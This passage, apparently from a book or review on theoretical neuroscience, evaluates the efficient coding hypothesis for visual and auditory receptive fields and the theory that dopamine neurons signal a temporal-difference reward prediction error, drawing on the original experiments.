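Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, compared the two kinds of solution on patches of natural scenes. The sum-and-difference kind, principal components analysis, gives striped filters that cover the whole patch. The subtracting kind gives filters with a one-pixel centre and a surround. Neither resembles a simple cell's receptive field. A few principal components do look oriented, but Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), showed that edges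 are not the cause, because they got identical-looking components from noise with the same amplitude at each spatial frequency as natural images.

Pairwise correlations are equivalent to the power spectrum, which records how strong each grating in an image is but not where its stripes fall. An edge depends on where they fall, because it is a sum of many gratings whose stripes line up at one place. Bell and Sejnowski point out that an image looks like noise when this alignment is scrambled but is still recognizable when its spectrum is flattened.

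Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated the same point with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured how often each combination of values occurred in pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, then generated a new image with the same statistics. The new image contained no lines, but the lines came back when they instead matched the statistics of three-by-three blocks of pixels. It takes at least three points to tell whether they lie along a line.

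### A penalty on activity

Olshausen and Field started from a guess about natural images, which was that a few elements from a large set are enough to build any one of them. They wrote a patch of image as a weighted sum,

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

The patterns φᵢ, called basis functions, are the same for every image, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of φᵢ in a particular image. To compare the model with the brain, researchers treat each i as a cell and aᵢ as its activity. The code is sparse if only a few coefficients for each image are far from zero.

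Their reason for wanting sparseness came from Barlow. The sum of the coefficients' separate entropies is at least their joint entropy, and equals it only when the coefficients are independent. If the code keeps all the information, the joint entropy is fixed, so lowering the separate entropies reduces dependence. A sparse coefficient, which is usually near zero and occasionally large, has a low entropy for its variance.

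The quantity to minimize is

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over all the pixels and measures the error in reconstructing the image. The second term is a penalty on activity, λ sets its weight and σ is a scale. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S and got similar results with all three. To see how the penalty works, compare two coefficients of 5 and 0 with two of 3 and 4. The sum of squares is 25 in both cases, but with σ = 1 and the logarithmic penalty, the first pair costs 3.3 and the second 5.1. The penalty is smaller when one cell does the work of two.

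Learning alternates between two steps. First, the basis functions stay fixed while the coefficients for one image settle to the values that minimize E. They change at the rate

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ),

where bᵢ measures how well the image matches φᵢ, Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between φᵢ and φⱼ, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. Two cells with similar patterns therefore inhibit each other, and the last term pushes every cell towards silence. Second, after many images, each basis function changes by a small amount

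Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩,

where Î is the reconstructed image, η is a small constant and the brackets denote an average over images. If a cell was active and the reconstruction still lacked something, its pattern shifts towards what was missing. Large patterns with small coefficients would escape the penalty, so Olshausen and Field kept adjusting the patterns' sizes to give every coefficient the same variance.

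They first tried the procedure on three sets of artificial images, one built from single pixels, one from gratings and one from small striped patches. Starting from random patterns, it recovered these ingredients each time. This control shows that the procedure does not turn everything into edges.

The real images were ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, which Olshausen and Field whitened and slightly blurred. After about 400,000 presentations of patches 16 pixels square, nearly all of the 192 basis functions were localized, oriented and bandpass. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The average entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0, with a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the images' variance.

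The calculation used no brain recordings, so the match is use-novel in the same way as Atick and Redlich's. But simple cells had been well known for decades, and Olshausen and Field describe several earlier attempts to obtain such fields from natural images, none fully successful. Theorists were searching for an objective that gave a known answer, so their success is less impressive than if they had chosen a single objective in advance. The result also did not explain the preference of some simple cells for one direction of motion or the strongly nonlinear responses of cells further along in V1, which Olshausen and Field left for later. Researchers have since used the objective in sparse autoencoders to study artificial networks.

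### Independence instead of sparseness

Bell and Sejnowski reached similar filters by a different route. They passed each filter's output u through an S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and maximized the joint entropy of the results. For two outputs this is

H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂),

where I is the information they share. The joint entropy is highest when each output uses all its levels equally and the two share nothing. Each output uses its levels equally when the curve matches the cumulative distribution of u, which is the condition Laughlin had found for the fly. The method is a form of independent component analysis, and its goal is stricter than decorrelation because it rules out dependence of every kind.

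Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches from four scenes of trees and leaves, and most of the filters became localized and oriented. They measured sparseness by kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails. The average kurtosis was 10.04 for the new filters, 4.5 for the centre-surround filters and 3.74 for the principal components, so filters trained for independence were also sparse. This result was partly built into the method, because the S-shaped curve they chose amounts to assuming that the independent components are sparse.

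The filters also responded mostly to high spatial frequencies, whereas cells in V1 cover several octaves. When Bell and Sejnowski reran the procedure on Olshausen's preprocessed photographs, they got patterns at several scales, as he had. The models' resemblance to the cortex therefore depends partly on how the images are prepared. Bell and Sejnowski also doubted that noise belonged in such theories, since photoreceptors can detect single photons and nothing in a signal's structure marks part of it as noise. Later work on the retina contradicted this view.

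### Sound

Theorists had developed these objectives for images, so hearing offered a test on different data. The cochlea, in the inner ear, separates sound into frequencies, and each fibre of the auditory nerve responds to a narrow band of them. Fibres tuned to higher frequencies respond to wider bands.

In 2002 Michael Lewicki applied independent component analysis to natural sounds. For animal calls, the best filters resembled a Fourier transform, in which all the bands are equally wide. For non-biological environmental sounds, they resembled wavelets, whose bands widen in proportion to frequency. The widths scaled as they do in the auditory nerve only when he combined both kinds of sound. Efficient coding could have failed this test, but nobody had measured the mixture of sounds that mammals heard as they evolved, so Lewicki was partly free to choose it.

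His method cut sound into blocks of fixed length, which can split an event between two blocks. Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters* (2004), removed the blocks. They described a sound as a sum of short waveforms, called kernels, each of which can start at any moment:

x(t) = Σₘ Σᵢ sᵢᵐ φₘ(t − τᵢᵐ) + noise.

Here φₘ is the m-th kernel, τᵢᵐ is the time of its i-th appearance and sᵢᵐ is the size of that appearance, which represents the spikes of a small group of nerve fibres. To encode a sound, the program finds the kernel and time that best match it, subtracts that contribution and repeats the search on the remainder until no match exceeds a threshold. Each kernel is then updated by the same rule as in sparse coding, in proportion to its activity multiplied by the reconstruction error.

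Smith and Lewicki started with 30 random kernels and trained them on recorded English sentences. The kernels developed an abrupt start and a slow decay, like filters measured in the auditory nerve. Physiologists estimate those filters by averaging the sound that precedes each spike. Of the 30 kernels, 25 correlated above 0.8 with a filter measured in cats, and the other five correlated above 0.5.

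These correlations slightly overstate the support for the theory, because Smith and Lewicki picked the closest filter for each kernel from a large collection and aligned the two by hand. The relation between bandwidth and frequency is better evidence because it describes the whole population. The learned kernels followed the slope of the cat data, apparently even where that slope changes at the lowest and highest frequencies. Between 10 and 20 kilobits per second, the learned code's fidelity was also about twice that of Fourier or wavelet codes, though those did much better above 60 kilobits per second.

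It is odd that the best filters for encoding English speech match the tuning of the cat's auditory nerve. Smith and Lewicki's fuller 2006 paper prompted the proposal that speech is adapted to the hearing that people share with other mammals. The match alone cannot establish this because, as with Barnes's planets, the derivation works equally well in either direction, from speech to hearing or from hearing to speech. Stilp and Assgari (2015) raised the more practical objection that these analyses of speech had used only American English. They repeated the 2002 method on languages from around the world and found that the best filters still generally align with the tuning of the auditory nerve.

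Later work extended the approach from the auditory nerve to the midbrain, where neurons respond to modulations, which are slower changes in a sound's loudness and pitch content. The filters of these neurons whiten the signal again by roughly equalizing the power of the modulations in natural sounds. In *Two stages of bandwidth scaling drives efficient neural coding of natural sounds*, He, Stevenson and Escabí (2023) modelled both stages together and concluded that this kind of tuning at successive levels uses neural resources more efficiently.

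### A billion cells for two million fibres

Barlow's *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) addressed the most obvious objection to his theory. A person's two optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while V1 alone probably has about a billion neurons. Processing cannot create information, so if the cortex has more capacity than the nerve, its code must be more redundant.

The cortex could in principle have the same capacity as the optic nerve if its cells fired very rarely. By Barlow's 1961 formula, if each optic nerve fibre fired about ten times a second, 500 times as many cortical cells would match the nerve's total capacity only if each fired about once every three minutes. Barlow had once hoped for something like this, but estimates of cortical firing rates rose when physiologists began recording from animals without anaesthetic, and he saw no convincing evidence of a large number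 of nearly silent cells.

Simoncelli (2003) defended the theory in *Vision and the statistics of the visual environment*, replying that the argument against it assumes all neurons have the same coding capacity. Cortical cells may use a different code, or spread information over longer periods. He also noted that a study of the auditory system had found redundancy falling from one stage to the next. The reply is reasonable, but the theory makes no prediction for V1 until someone measures how much information a cortical cell can carry.

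Barlow instead changed the theory, arguing that a compressed code would be bad for learning because an animal needs to know how often things happen. Ten cells that are each on or off can label 1,024 inputs, but each cell is then active for half of them, so no single cell's activity shows how often a particular input has occurred. Estimating that frequency from all ten cells together introduces errors. In the simpler of two models that Barlow and a colleague analysed, reliable counting took roughly as many cells as there are inputs, or about a thousand in this example.

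He therefore concluded that he had been right about the importance of redundancy and wrong about compression. In his revised theory, the brain should convert hidden redundancy (the kind that appears only in combinations of signals) into an obvious form, rather than remove it. An edge-detecting cell does this by directly signaling a pattern that was previously spread over many inputs. Sparse coding also fits the revision. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined codes with more elements than input dimensions and suggested that V1 might use one. But the revision no longer named a quantity to be minimized, as the 1961 hypothesis had, and Barlow came to doubt whether Shannon's redundancy was the right thing to measure.

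### Correlated cells in the retina

Efficient coding seemed safer in the retina, because the optic nerve is a bottleneck. But several experimenters had found that neighbouring ganglion cells, whose axons make up the nerve, tend to fire together. Simoncelli pointed out that most of these experiments used artificial stimuli, for which the theory makes no predictions. He added that under the hypothesis the system only tends towards independence, and neural constraints might prevent it from getting there. The second argument could explain away any result unless the constraints are specified.

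In 2005 Jason Puchalla, Michael Berry and colleagues addressed the point about artificial stimuli by including natural scenes when they recorded from many ganglion cells at once in salamander retinas. Pairs of cells up to half a millimetre apart carried overlapping information. The overlap in each pair was moderate, but every cell had many such neighbours, so the population represented the visual scene about ten times over.

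In 2012, Xaq Pitkow and Markus Meister reported that ganglion cells' spikes were less correlated than the images themselves. Most of the reduction came from the threshold that a cell's input must exceed before it fires, and a smaller part came from the centre and surround. For example, if two cells' inputs follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and each cell fires whenever its input is above average, the correlation between their firing is 0.33. If each fires only when its input is more than two standard deviations above average, the correlation drops to 0.16, because small shared fluctuations leave both cells silent. Pitkow and Meister calculated that in both salamanders and macaques, the thresholds were close to the best possible for noisy spike trains. Their results were consistent with the goal that Atick and Redlich had proposed, but the surround contributed less to it than Atick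 and Redlich had supposed.

Dan and colleagues' experiment had excluded eye movements, and including them strengthened the evidence against efficient coding. In 2025 Dimokratis Karamanlis, Tim Gollisch and colleagues published recordings from marmoset and mouse retinas shown natural images that moved as they would when each animal shifted its gaze. Ganglion cells, even of different types, often fired together when a shift brought a region of high local contrast into view. The correlations arose because some cells combine their inputs nonlinearly, and they varied with cell type. Since gaze shifts dominate what an eye normally sees, this is a serious failure of redundancy reduction. The correlated spikes may be useful to the brain as a signal that something detailed has come into view, which is a different function from encoding images economically.

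### Shapes the models missed

Two sets of receptive fields can have the same average bandwidth and length and still look different. In 2002 Dario Ringach measured the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques and compared the whole collection with the filters from sparse coding and independent component analysis. Many of the real fields were compact blobs with one or two strips and little preference for orientation. The models produced too few of these and too many fields with several strips.

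Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer replied in 2007 with a different penalty. Their network limits how many cells are active, regardless of how active each one is, and it produced the blob-shaped receptive fields as well as the striped ones. The penalty is plausible, since a silent cell uses less energy than a weakly active one. But they already had Ringach's measurements when they chose it, so the model accommodated those data rather than predicting them. The new penalty also left a biological problem unsolved. In several of these networks, a synapse can change correctly only if it has information about the receptive fields of many other, often distant, neurons, information that real synapses probably lack.

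### Noise, energy and the placement of cells

The more convincing replies came from theorists who added physical limits that others could measure. Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli built a model in 2011 in which both the incoming image and the cells' responses are noisy and every spike has a cost. They chose the filters w and response curves f to maximize

I(x; r) − λ Σⱼ ⟨rⱼ⟩, with rⱼ = fⱼ(wⱼ · (x + input noise)) + output noise.

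I(x; r) is the information that the responses r carry about the image x, and ⟨rⱼ⟩ is the average firing rate of cell j. With realistic noise, the filters became centre-surround and split into ON cells, which respond to light in the centre, and OFF cells, which respond to dark. The OFF cells were smaller and more numerous, as they are in primates. This asymmetry was not built into the model, and presumably arises because natural images are asymmetrical about their average brightness. Without noise, the same method gave oriented filters like those of V1.

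One objective therefore yields the receptive fields of both the retina and the cortex, depending on the noise. This counts against Bell and Sejnowski's suggestion that theorists can ignore noise. But cortical neurons are noisy too, and the model does not explain why they should have the filters of a noiseless system.

In 2012 Eizaburo Doi and colleagues tested the theory against recordings of how strongly each cone, the photoreceptor for daylight vision, drives each ganglion cell in a patch of primate retina. They calculated the best possible set of connections for the same number of ganglion cells, the same total variance of responses and the same total synaptic strength. The real retina transmitted 80 per cent as much spatial information as the ideal one, and redundancy among cells of the same type was about 30 per cent in both. An efficient code should therefore have some redundancy when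 its cells are noisy, because repeating a signal protects it. Doi's measure of redundancy differs from Puchalla's, so the 30 per cent does not by itself explain the tenfold overlap in salamanders.

Efficient coding also predicts how cells in the retina are arranged. The receptive fields of each type of ganglion cell cover the retina in a regular pattern called a mosaic. The ON and OFF versions of a type form two mosaics, which could be aligned, anti-aligned or unrelated. In 2021 Suva Roy, Greg Field, John Pearson and colleagues calculated that for natural scenes the two should be anti-aligned, meaning that the centres of one mosaic lie farther from those of the other than they would by chance. In large-scale recordings from rats and primates, pairs of mosaics that respond to the same feature were anti-aligned, as predicted, while mosaics for different features were independent of each other.

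This is a good test because theorists were not trying to reproduce an arrangement they already knew about, and two of the three possible outcomes would have counted against the calculation. But in a companion study the same year, Na Young Jun, Field and Pearson found that the best arrangement switches between aligned and anti-aligned depending on the amount of noise and the statistics of the scenes. Someone who had found aligned mosaics could therefore have attributed them to a different level of noise. The strength of the prediction depends on how good the evidence is that real retinas have the noise the model assumes.

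Other tests examined how fast a code adapts, a question Barlow had left open in 1961. According to DeWeese and Zador's *Efficiency measures* (2006), Tatyana Sharpee and colleagues showed that neurons in the visual cortex adjust to an experiment's stimuli over seconds or minutes, which increases the information they transmit. The cells in the cat's thalamus had not adjusted to white noise in this way. The theory does not yet predict which parts of a code will adapt.

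### Can some objective fit any result?

According to Atick and Redlich's formula, the best gain K at each spatial frequency without noise satisfies K²R = ρ, where R is the power of the scenes and ρ is a constant. Whatever gain a physiologist measures, a theorist can calculate an R, equal to ρ/K², for which that gain is perfectly efficient. The formula is testable only because Field measured R independently, from photographs. Every other part of the theory, including the noise, the costs and the purpose of the code, also needs independent evidence.

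Simoncelli considered the most fundamental problem with the efficient coding hypothesis to be that it doesn't specify the distribution of natural images or the definition of a neural response. A researcher therefore has to choose which images count as natural, which neurons should be efficient, and whether to count spikes or time them. He also described a case in which the theory was adjusted to fit a conflicting result. With a fixed average firing rate and no noise, a cell transmits the most information when its firing rates follow an exponential distribution. Researchers found that distribution in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, but a later study of one of the monkey areas found it in only a minority of cells. A theorist then showed that adding noise to the calculation could account for the difference. The noise can be measured, but this explanation was proposed only after the conflicting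 result was known.

Matthew Chalk, Olivier Marre and Gašper Tkačik responded in 2018 by putting the variants into one framework. Their models differ in how much information the cells can carry, how long a stretch of responses is available for reading out the signal, and whether the aim is to recover past input or predict future input. If noise is low and the aim is to encode the past, the cells should always decorrelate their input. If the aim is to predict the future, they should sometimes do the opposite, depending on how the stimulus changes over time. Because the predictions differ, an experiment can tell the variants apart.

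This answers the objection that the theory makes no specific predictions, but it also means the theory allows more results. A cell that fails to decorrelate is no longer a counterexample, since it may be optimized for prediction instead. To justify that explanation, an experimenter would have to infer what the cell is optimized for from one set of stimuli, then show that it responds to another set as that objective requires.

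Wiktor Młynarski, Tkačik and two colleagues proposed in 2021 to treat optimality as a matter of degree. They write θ for a cell's parameters and U(θ) for how well those parameters achieve a proposed goal. Before seeing any data, they give each set of parameters the probability

P(θ) ∝ exp[β U(θ)].

If β is zero, all parameters are equally likely and the goal is irrelevant. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best parameters. The data then indicate which values of β are credible, and a value clearly above zero is evidence that the cells are closer to the optimum than they would be by chance. This improves on laying a theoretical curve over a measured one because it accounts for how common good parameters are. For example, if half of all possible filters are 90 per cent efficient, finding one of them in a cell is weak evidence of optimisation.

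The method still tests only the goal that a researcher proposes, over the range of parameters they consider possible. A researcher who tries twenty goals on the same cells can expect one to look good by chance. The usual remedy is to fix the goal and the constraints using some of the cells and then test them on the others, but few studies of efficient coding have done this.

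## 1990 to 2005: dopamine as a reward prediction error

Unlike efficient coding, the dopamine theory is about how valuable a signal is to the animal. It began with monkey recordings that fitted neither of the two usual ideas about what dopamine does.

### Pleasure, movement and juice

Most of the brain's dopamine cells lie in the midbrain, in the substantia nigra and the neighbouring ventral tegmental area. One idea was that these cells control movement, because people who lose them, as in Parkinson's disease, have great difficulty moving. The other was that dopamine produces pleasure, and in 1982 the psychologist Roy Wise argued that drugs that block dopamine take the pleasure out of rewards. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed the evidence linking dopamine to reward. Rats press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways through an implanted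 electrode, and often prefer this to food or sex. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on other cells. Animals learn to press a bar for food more slowly when given drugs that block dopamine receptors.

None of this showed what the cells signal from moment to moment. From the 1980s the physiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In an experiment he published with Ranulfo Romo in 1990, a monkey reached into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple stuck to a wire. Over 80 per cent of the neurons fired a burst when the monkey's hand touched the apple, but did not respond to the arm movement, an empty box or the bare wire. When the box's door opened just before each reach, 77 per cent of the neurons fired a burst at the opening and did not respond to the food.

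Tomas Ljungberg, Paul Apicella and Schultz found the same shift in 1992 in monkeys learning to press a lever after a light came on. Juice arrived half a second after the press. Early in training the neurons responded to the juice, and after training they responded to the light instead. In a related task, a monkey that pressed the wrong lever got no juice, and the neurons' firing rate fell at the moment the juice would have come.

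If dopamine neurons signaled pleasure, they should still respond to the juice once it becomes predictable, since an expected drink is presumably still pleasant. If they signaled movement, they should respond during the reach. But Schultz and his colleagues were not yet thinking of predictions. In 1993 they noticed that the neurons kept firing at their normal rate between the light and the juice, and took this as a sign that dopamine neurons do not represent the expectation of reward.

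### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Psychologists already had a theory of conditioning in which expectation matters, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972. In conditioning, an animal learns that a cue such as a light predicts food. Older theories held that pairing the cue with food was enough for this learning, but Leon Kamin's work on an effect called blocking showed in 1969 that it was not. If a rat first learns that a light predicts food, and then the light and a sound together precede the same food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound.

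Braun (2021), in *Lecture 09 Rescorla Wagner rule 2020*, gives the rule in symbols. Let uᵢ be 1 if cue i is present on a trial and 0 if it is absent, and let wᵢ be the reward that the animal has learned to expect from it. The total expected reward is

v = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ.

If the animal receives reward r, the prediction error is δ = r − v, and each cue's weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η δ uᵢ,

where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Blocking follows at once. After the first stage the light has a weight of 1, so when light and sound appear together v is already 1. The food produces no error, and the sound's weight stays at 0.

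The rule also covers overshadowing, in which two cues trained together each gain less weight than they would alone. With η = 0.5, two new cues and a reward of 1, the first error is 1 and each weight rises to 0.5. The weights now sum to 1, so the error is zero and learning stops, whereas the weight of a cue trained alone would keep rising toward 1. In extinction, the reward stops, so the error becomes negative and the weights fall.

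The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot represent when in a trial the reward comes. It also fails to explain secondary conditioning, in which an animal learns to value a sound that precedes a light it already values, even when no food follows the pair. Without food, the rule's error is never positive, so the sound cannot gain value.

### The temporal-difference error

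The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed these limits in the 1980s. They took their inspiration from conditioning, but the method was general, and Gerald Tesauro later used it to train a backgammon program to a world-class standard. In temporal-difference learning, the quantity to predict is the sum of all the rewards still to come in a trial, with later rewards counting for less:

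V(t) = E[r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …].

E denotes the average over possible futures and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. To check such a prediction directly, an animal would have to wait until the trial ended and remember everything it had predicted along the way. The definition contains a shortcut. Every term after the first has a factor of γ, and taking it out leaves the same sum starting one step later, so

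V(t) = E[r(t) + γ V(t+1)].

If the animal's estimates are correct, the two sides agree on average. The amount by which they disagree on a given occasion is the TD error,

δ(t) = r(t) + γ V(t+1) − V(t),

that is, the reward, plus the discounted value of the next moment, minus the value of the present one. The animal can calculate it one step later, without waiting for the end of the trial. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, it then changes each estimate by a fraction of the error. The derivation assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and not on how the animal got there.

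This error can be positive without a reward, because V(t+1) can be higher than V(t). A sound followed by a valued light therefore acquires value, which explains secondary conditioning.

### Three trials

Suppose a cue appears at unpredictable moments and a reward of 1 follows one step later, with no discounting (γ = 1) and a learning rate of 0.5. Let V be the cue's learned value, which starts at 0. Because the cue is unpredictable, the value of the time before it stays at 0. When the cue appears, the reward is 0 and the value goes from 0 to V, so the error is V. When the reward arrives, no further reward is expected, so the error is 1 − V. V then rises by half of this second error.

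| Trial | Error at the cue | Error at the reward | Value of the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error moves from the reward to the cue, as the bursts did in Schultz's monkeys. After full learning V is 1, so if the reward does not come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the dip in firing. Between the cue and the reward the value stays constant, so the error is zero however strongly the animal expects juice. This explains why the neurons were quiet during the wait, a finding that Schultz and his colleagues had considered important in 1993.

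With one more time step between cue and reward, the example would also produce an error of 0.5 in the middle of the interval on the second and third trials. The error should therefore move gradually earlier as training goes on. The recordings did not show a burst moving this way, and later experiments investigated the discrepancy.

The example has only one value to learn. The model also needs a way to keep track of time, because the dip must occur at the right moment, more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, assumed that a light starts a chain of signals, one active at each later time step, each with its own adjustable weight. They proposed no biological mechanism for the chain. Schultz and colleagues conceded in 1997 that virtually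 nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods.

### Fitted and foretold

Montague and colleagues proposed that the firing of dopamine neurons, measured relative to its baseline rate, is the TD error. Anatomy made this plausible because inputs from many regions converge on a small number of dopamine cells, which could add up reward and changes in prediction. The cells' axons also spread so widely that they could carry the same error to every area whose predictions need correcting.

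Their simulations reproduced the shift of the neurons' response from the juice to the light, the dip in firing after a wrong press, and a subtler result from 1993. In that task, a first light indicated which lever to press, and a second light told the monkey to go. The neurons responded to the second light when the delay between the two varied at random, but not when it was always exactly one second. In the model, the first light fully predicts a second light that comes after a fixed delay, so only a randomly timed one produces a prediction error.

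All of these data existed before the model, and according to the paper, the monkey recordings were one of the main constraints on the choice of learning rule. The data are still partly use-novel, because Sutton and Barto had derived the error for other purposes, so nobody could have shaped the formula to fit dopamine neurons. The modellers mainly had to choose the clock and the learning rate. The match was also only qualitative. Hodgkin and Huxley had calculated a speed in metres per second and compared it with a measured one, but the 1996 simulations did not produce a spike count to compare with a real neuron's.

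Montague and colleagues also used the prediction error to model choices. In a card game with two decks, each deck's payout depended on how many of the last 40 cards the player had taken from deck A. The best long-run strategy was to take about 80 per cent of cards from A. The model, which favoured choices that raised the error, settled at 30 to 41 per cent, where the two decks paid about the same. In preliminary experiments, most people got stuck near that point too, though a minority found the better strategy. People might get stuck for many other reasons, so this is weak evidence about dopamine.

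According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013), the 1996 paper was rejected seven times. Montague recalled that he and his colleagues had "tripped and guessed a basically correct setting" for the dopamine data.

The two papers also contained predictions. In 1996 Montague and colleagues simulated what would happen if a reward suddenly came earlier than usual, which they said nobody had tested. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues predicted that, in a sequence of cues, the burst should move to the earliest cue that reliably predicts the reward. The experiment with two lights had already largely shown this. Their newer prediction was that if a monkey has learned that one light leads to a second light and then to juice, leaving out the second light should produce a dip when that light usually appears.

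### Rewards at the wrong time

If a fully trained animal gets its reward early, the model still predicts a reward at the usual time. The value is therefore 1 both before and after the early reward, and the error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At the usual time, the value drops to 0 and no reward arrives, so the error is −1. The 1996 simulation accordingly showed a burst at the new time and a dip at the old one. If the reward comes late, the dip comes before the burst.

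Jeffrey Hollerman and Schultz tested this and published the full results in 1998. Monkeys chose between two pictures by touching a lever, and a correct choice earned juice one second later. When the juice came half a second late, 9 of 14 neurons fired less at the usual reward time and 8 of the 14 fired a burst when the juice arrived. When it came half a second early, 6 of 8 neurons fired a burst but did not fire less at the usual time.

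So half of the 1996 prediction about early rewards failed, because the dip did not appear. Montague and colleagues had said that the dip depended on the details of the clock and that the burst should not, so the failure counts mainly against the chain of signals that served as the clock, not against the prediction error. A modeller can remove the unwanted dip by assuming that the reward resets the clock. This is sensible, since an animal that has had its juice has no reason to expect more, but without a separate test the assumption is only a repair. Schultz and colleagues claimed in the main text of their 1997 article that the model accounted for the effects of changing the reward's timing, but the model as they specified it predicted the dip, which a note to the same article reported as missing, citing a conference abstract.

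Hollerman and Schultz also recorded the neurons while monkeys learned new pairs of pictures, which took about 12 trials. In the first two trials of a new pair, the neurons responded to juice by firing at nearly three times their background rate, and this response shrank as the monkeys improved. Half of the 66 neurons responded to juice early in learning, compared with 12 per cent when the pictures were familiar. When a monkey chose wrongly, firing fell in 70 per cent of the neurons tested, starting about a tenth of a second after the missed reward and lasting about 0.4 seconds on average.

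### Blocking in single neurons

In all these experiments, the cues that predicted reward had also often been followed by it, so a neuron might simply have learned to respond to anything paired with juice. Blocking separates this explanation from reward prediction error, because the blocked cue is paired with reward but there is no error to learn from.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, trained two monkeys with pictures on a screen. Juice followed picture A but not picture B. Then they added a new picture to each, X to A and Y to B, and gave juice equally often after both pairs. According to the theory, X should gain no value because A already predicts the juice. Y should gain value because B does not predict juice, which makes the juice after B and Y a surprise. They also kept showing B alone without juice,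 which should have stopped B from gaining value along with Y.

The monkeys behaved as the theory requires. When Waelti and colleagues later showed X or Y alone, the monkeys licked the juice spout for a median of 0 milliseconds with X and 323 with Y. The monkeys had looked at all four pictures, so they had not overlooked X.

The neurons behaved similarly. Of 85 tested, 39 responded to Y but not X, none responded only to X, 16 responded to both, and 30 responded to neither. When no juice followed Y, 30 neurons fired less at the time juice would have come, but only one did so after X. During training with the pairs, 19 of 38 neurons responded to the juice after B and Y, compared with 9 of 38 after A and X.

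The 16 neurons that responded to both pictures fit the theory less well, since ten of them responded about equally to the two. Waelti and colleagues attributed this to generalization, meaning that a neuron responds to a picture because it resembles one that predicts juice. Their evidence was that 13 of the 16 had also responded to B before it was ever paired with juice, and that a surprise reward after B still produced a burst, so B was not predicting reward. But a response to resemblance is not a prediction error as the equations define it, and the model has no term for it.

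This is the best of the early tests. Blocking was part of learning theory long before anyone applied that theory to dopamine, and equal responses to X and Y would have been a serious problem for it. The direction of the responses also favours a signed error, r − v, over theories in which outcomes better or worse than predicted raise attention by the same amount, |r − v|. However, Waelti and colleagues recorded only from neurons that fired when juice came without warning, about 75 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons, so their counts don't describe the whole population.

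### Graded probabilities

The tests so far compared only expected and unexpected rewards. In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Schultz varied how likely the reward was. They showed monkeys one of five pictures, each followed two seconds later by juice with its own probability p of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If juice has a value of 1, the cue's value should be p, and the errors should be p at the cue, 1 − p when juice comes and −p when it does not. At p = 0.25, juice gives an error of 0.75 and its absence gives −0.25. These errors average 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, so the cue's value is right on average, although every trial produces an error.

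Across 188 neurons, chosen without regard to how they responded, the burst after juice shrank and the burst after the picture grew as p, the probability of juice, increased. A straight line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the typical response to juice in one monkey and 92 per cent in the other, but only 80 and 69 per cent for the response to the picture. The dip after missing juice tended to deepen with p, but the trend was not statistically significant in either monkey. Juice still produced a burst whenever p was below 1, even after thousands of trials, as the theory predicts for an outcome that never becomes certain. Fiorillo and colleagues cautioned that the data did not establish the exact shape of the relation, and many single neurons did not distinguish all five probabilities.

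They also found that after pictures with an uncertain outcome, the average firing rate climbed slowly until the juice was due, which the theory had not predicted. It climbed most at p = 0.5, where 29 per cent of neurons showed a significant rise, compared with 9 per cent at p = 1. Fiorillo and colleagues interpreted the climb as a separate signal of uncertainty, which might help direct attention.

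Yael Niv and colleagues offered another explanation in 2005. When rewards are uncertain, every outcome shifts the values up or down, so small positive and negative errors keep occurring between the cue and the juice. These errors cancel on average, but a neuron with a low background rate can increase its firing far more than it can reduce it, so its firing averaged over many trials rises even though the errors sum to zero. Montague and colleagues had made a similar point about averaging in 1996, for their randomly timed light. The 2005 explanation keeps the theory intact without adding a new signal, but it relies on errors moving gradually back from reward to cue, which the recordings had not shown.

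### Past rewards and the missing negative error

Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, looked for the exact calculation that the neurons perform. In each four-second trial, monkeys got water only if they moved their eyes from one light to another during a hidden interval. The reward ranged from 0.2 millilitres at the start of the interval to 0.28 at the end. The interval shifted about every 100 trials, so the monkeys had to keep finding it again and the size of their rewards kept changing.

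If an animal updates its prediction by a fraction α of each error, the prediction is a weighted average of past rewards,

V = α [R₁ + (1 − α) R₂ + (1 − α)² R₃ + …],

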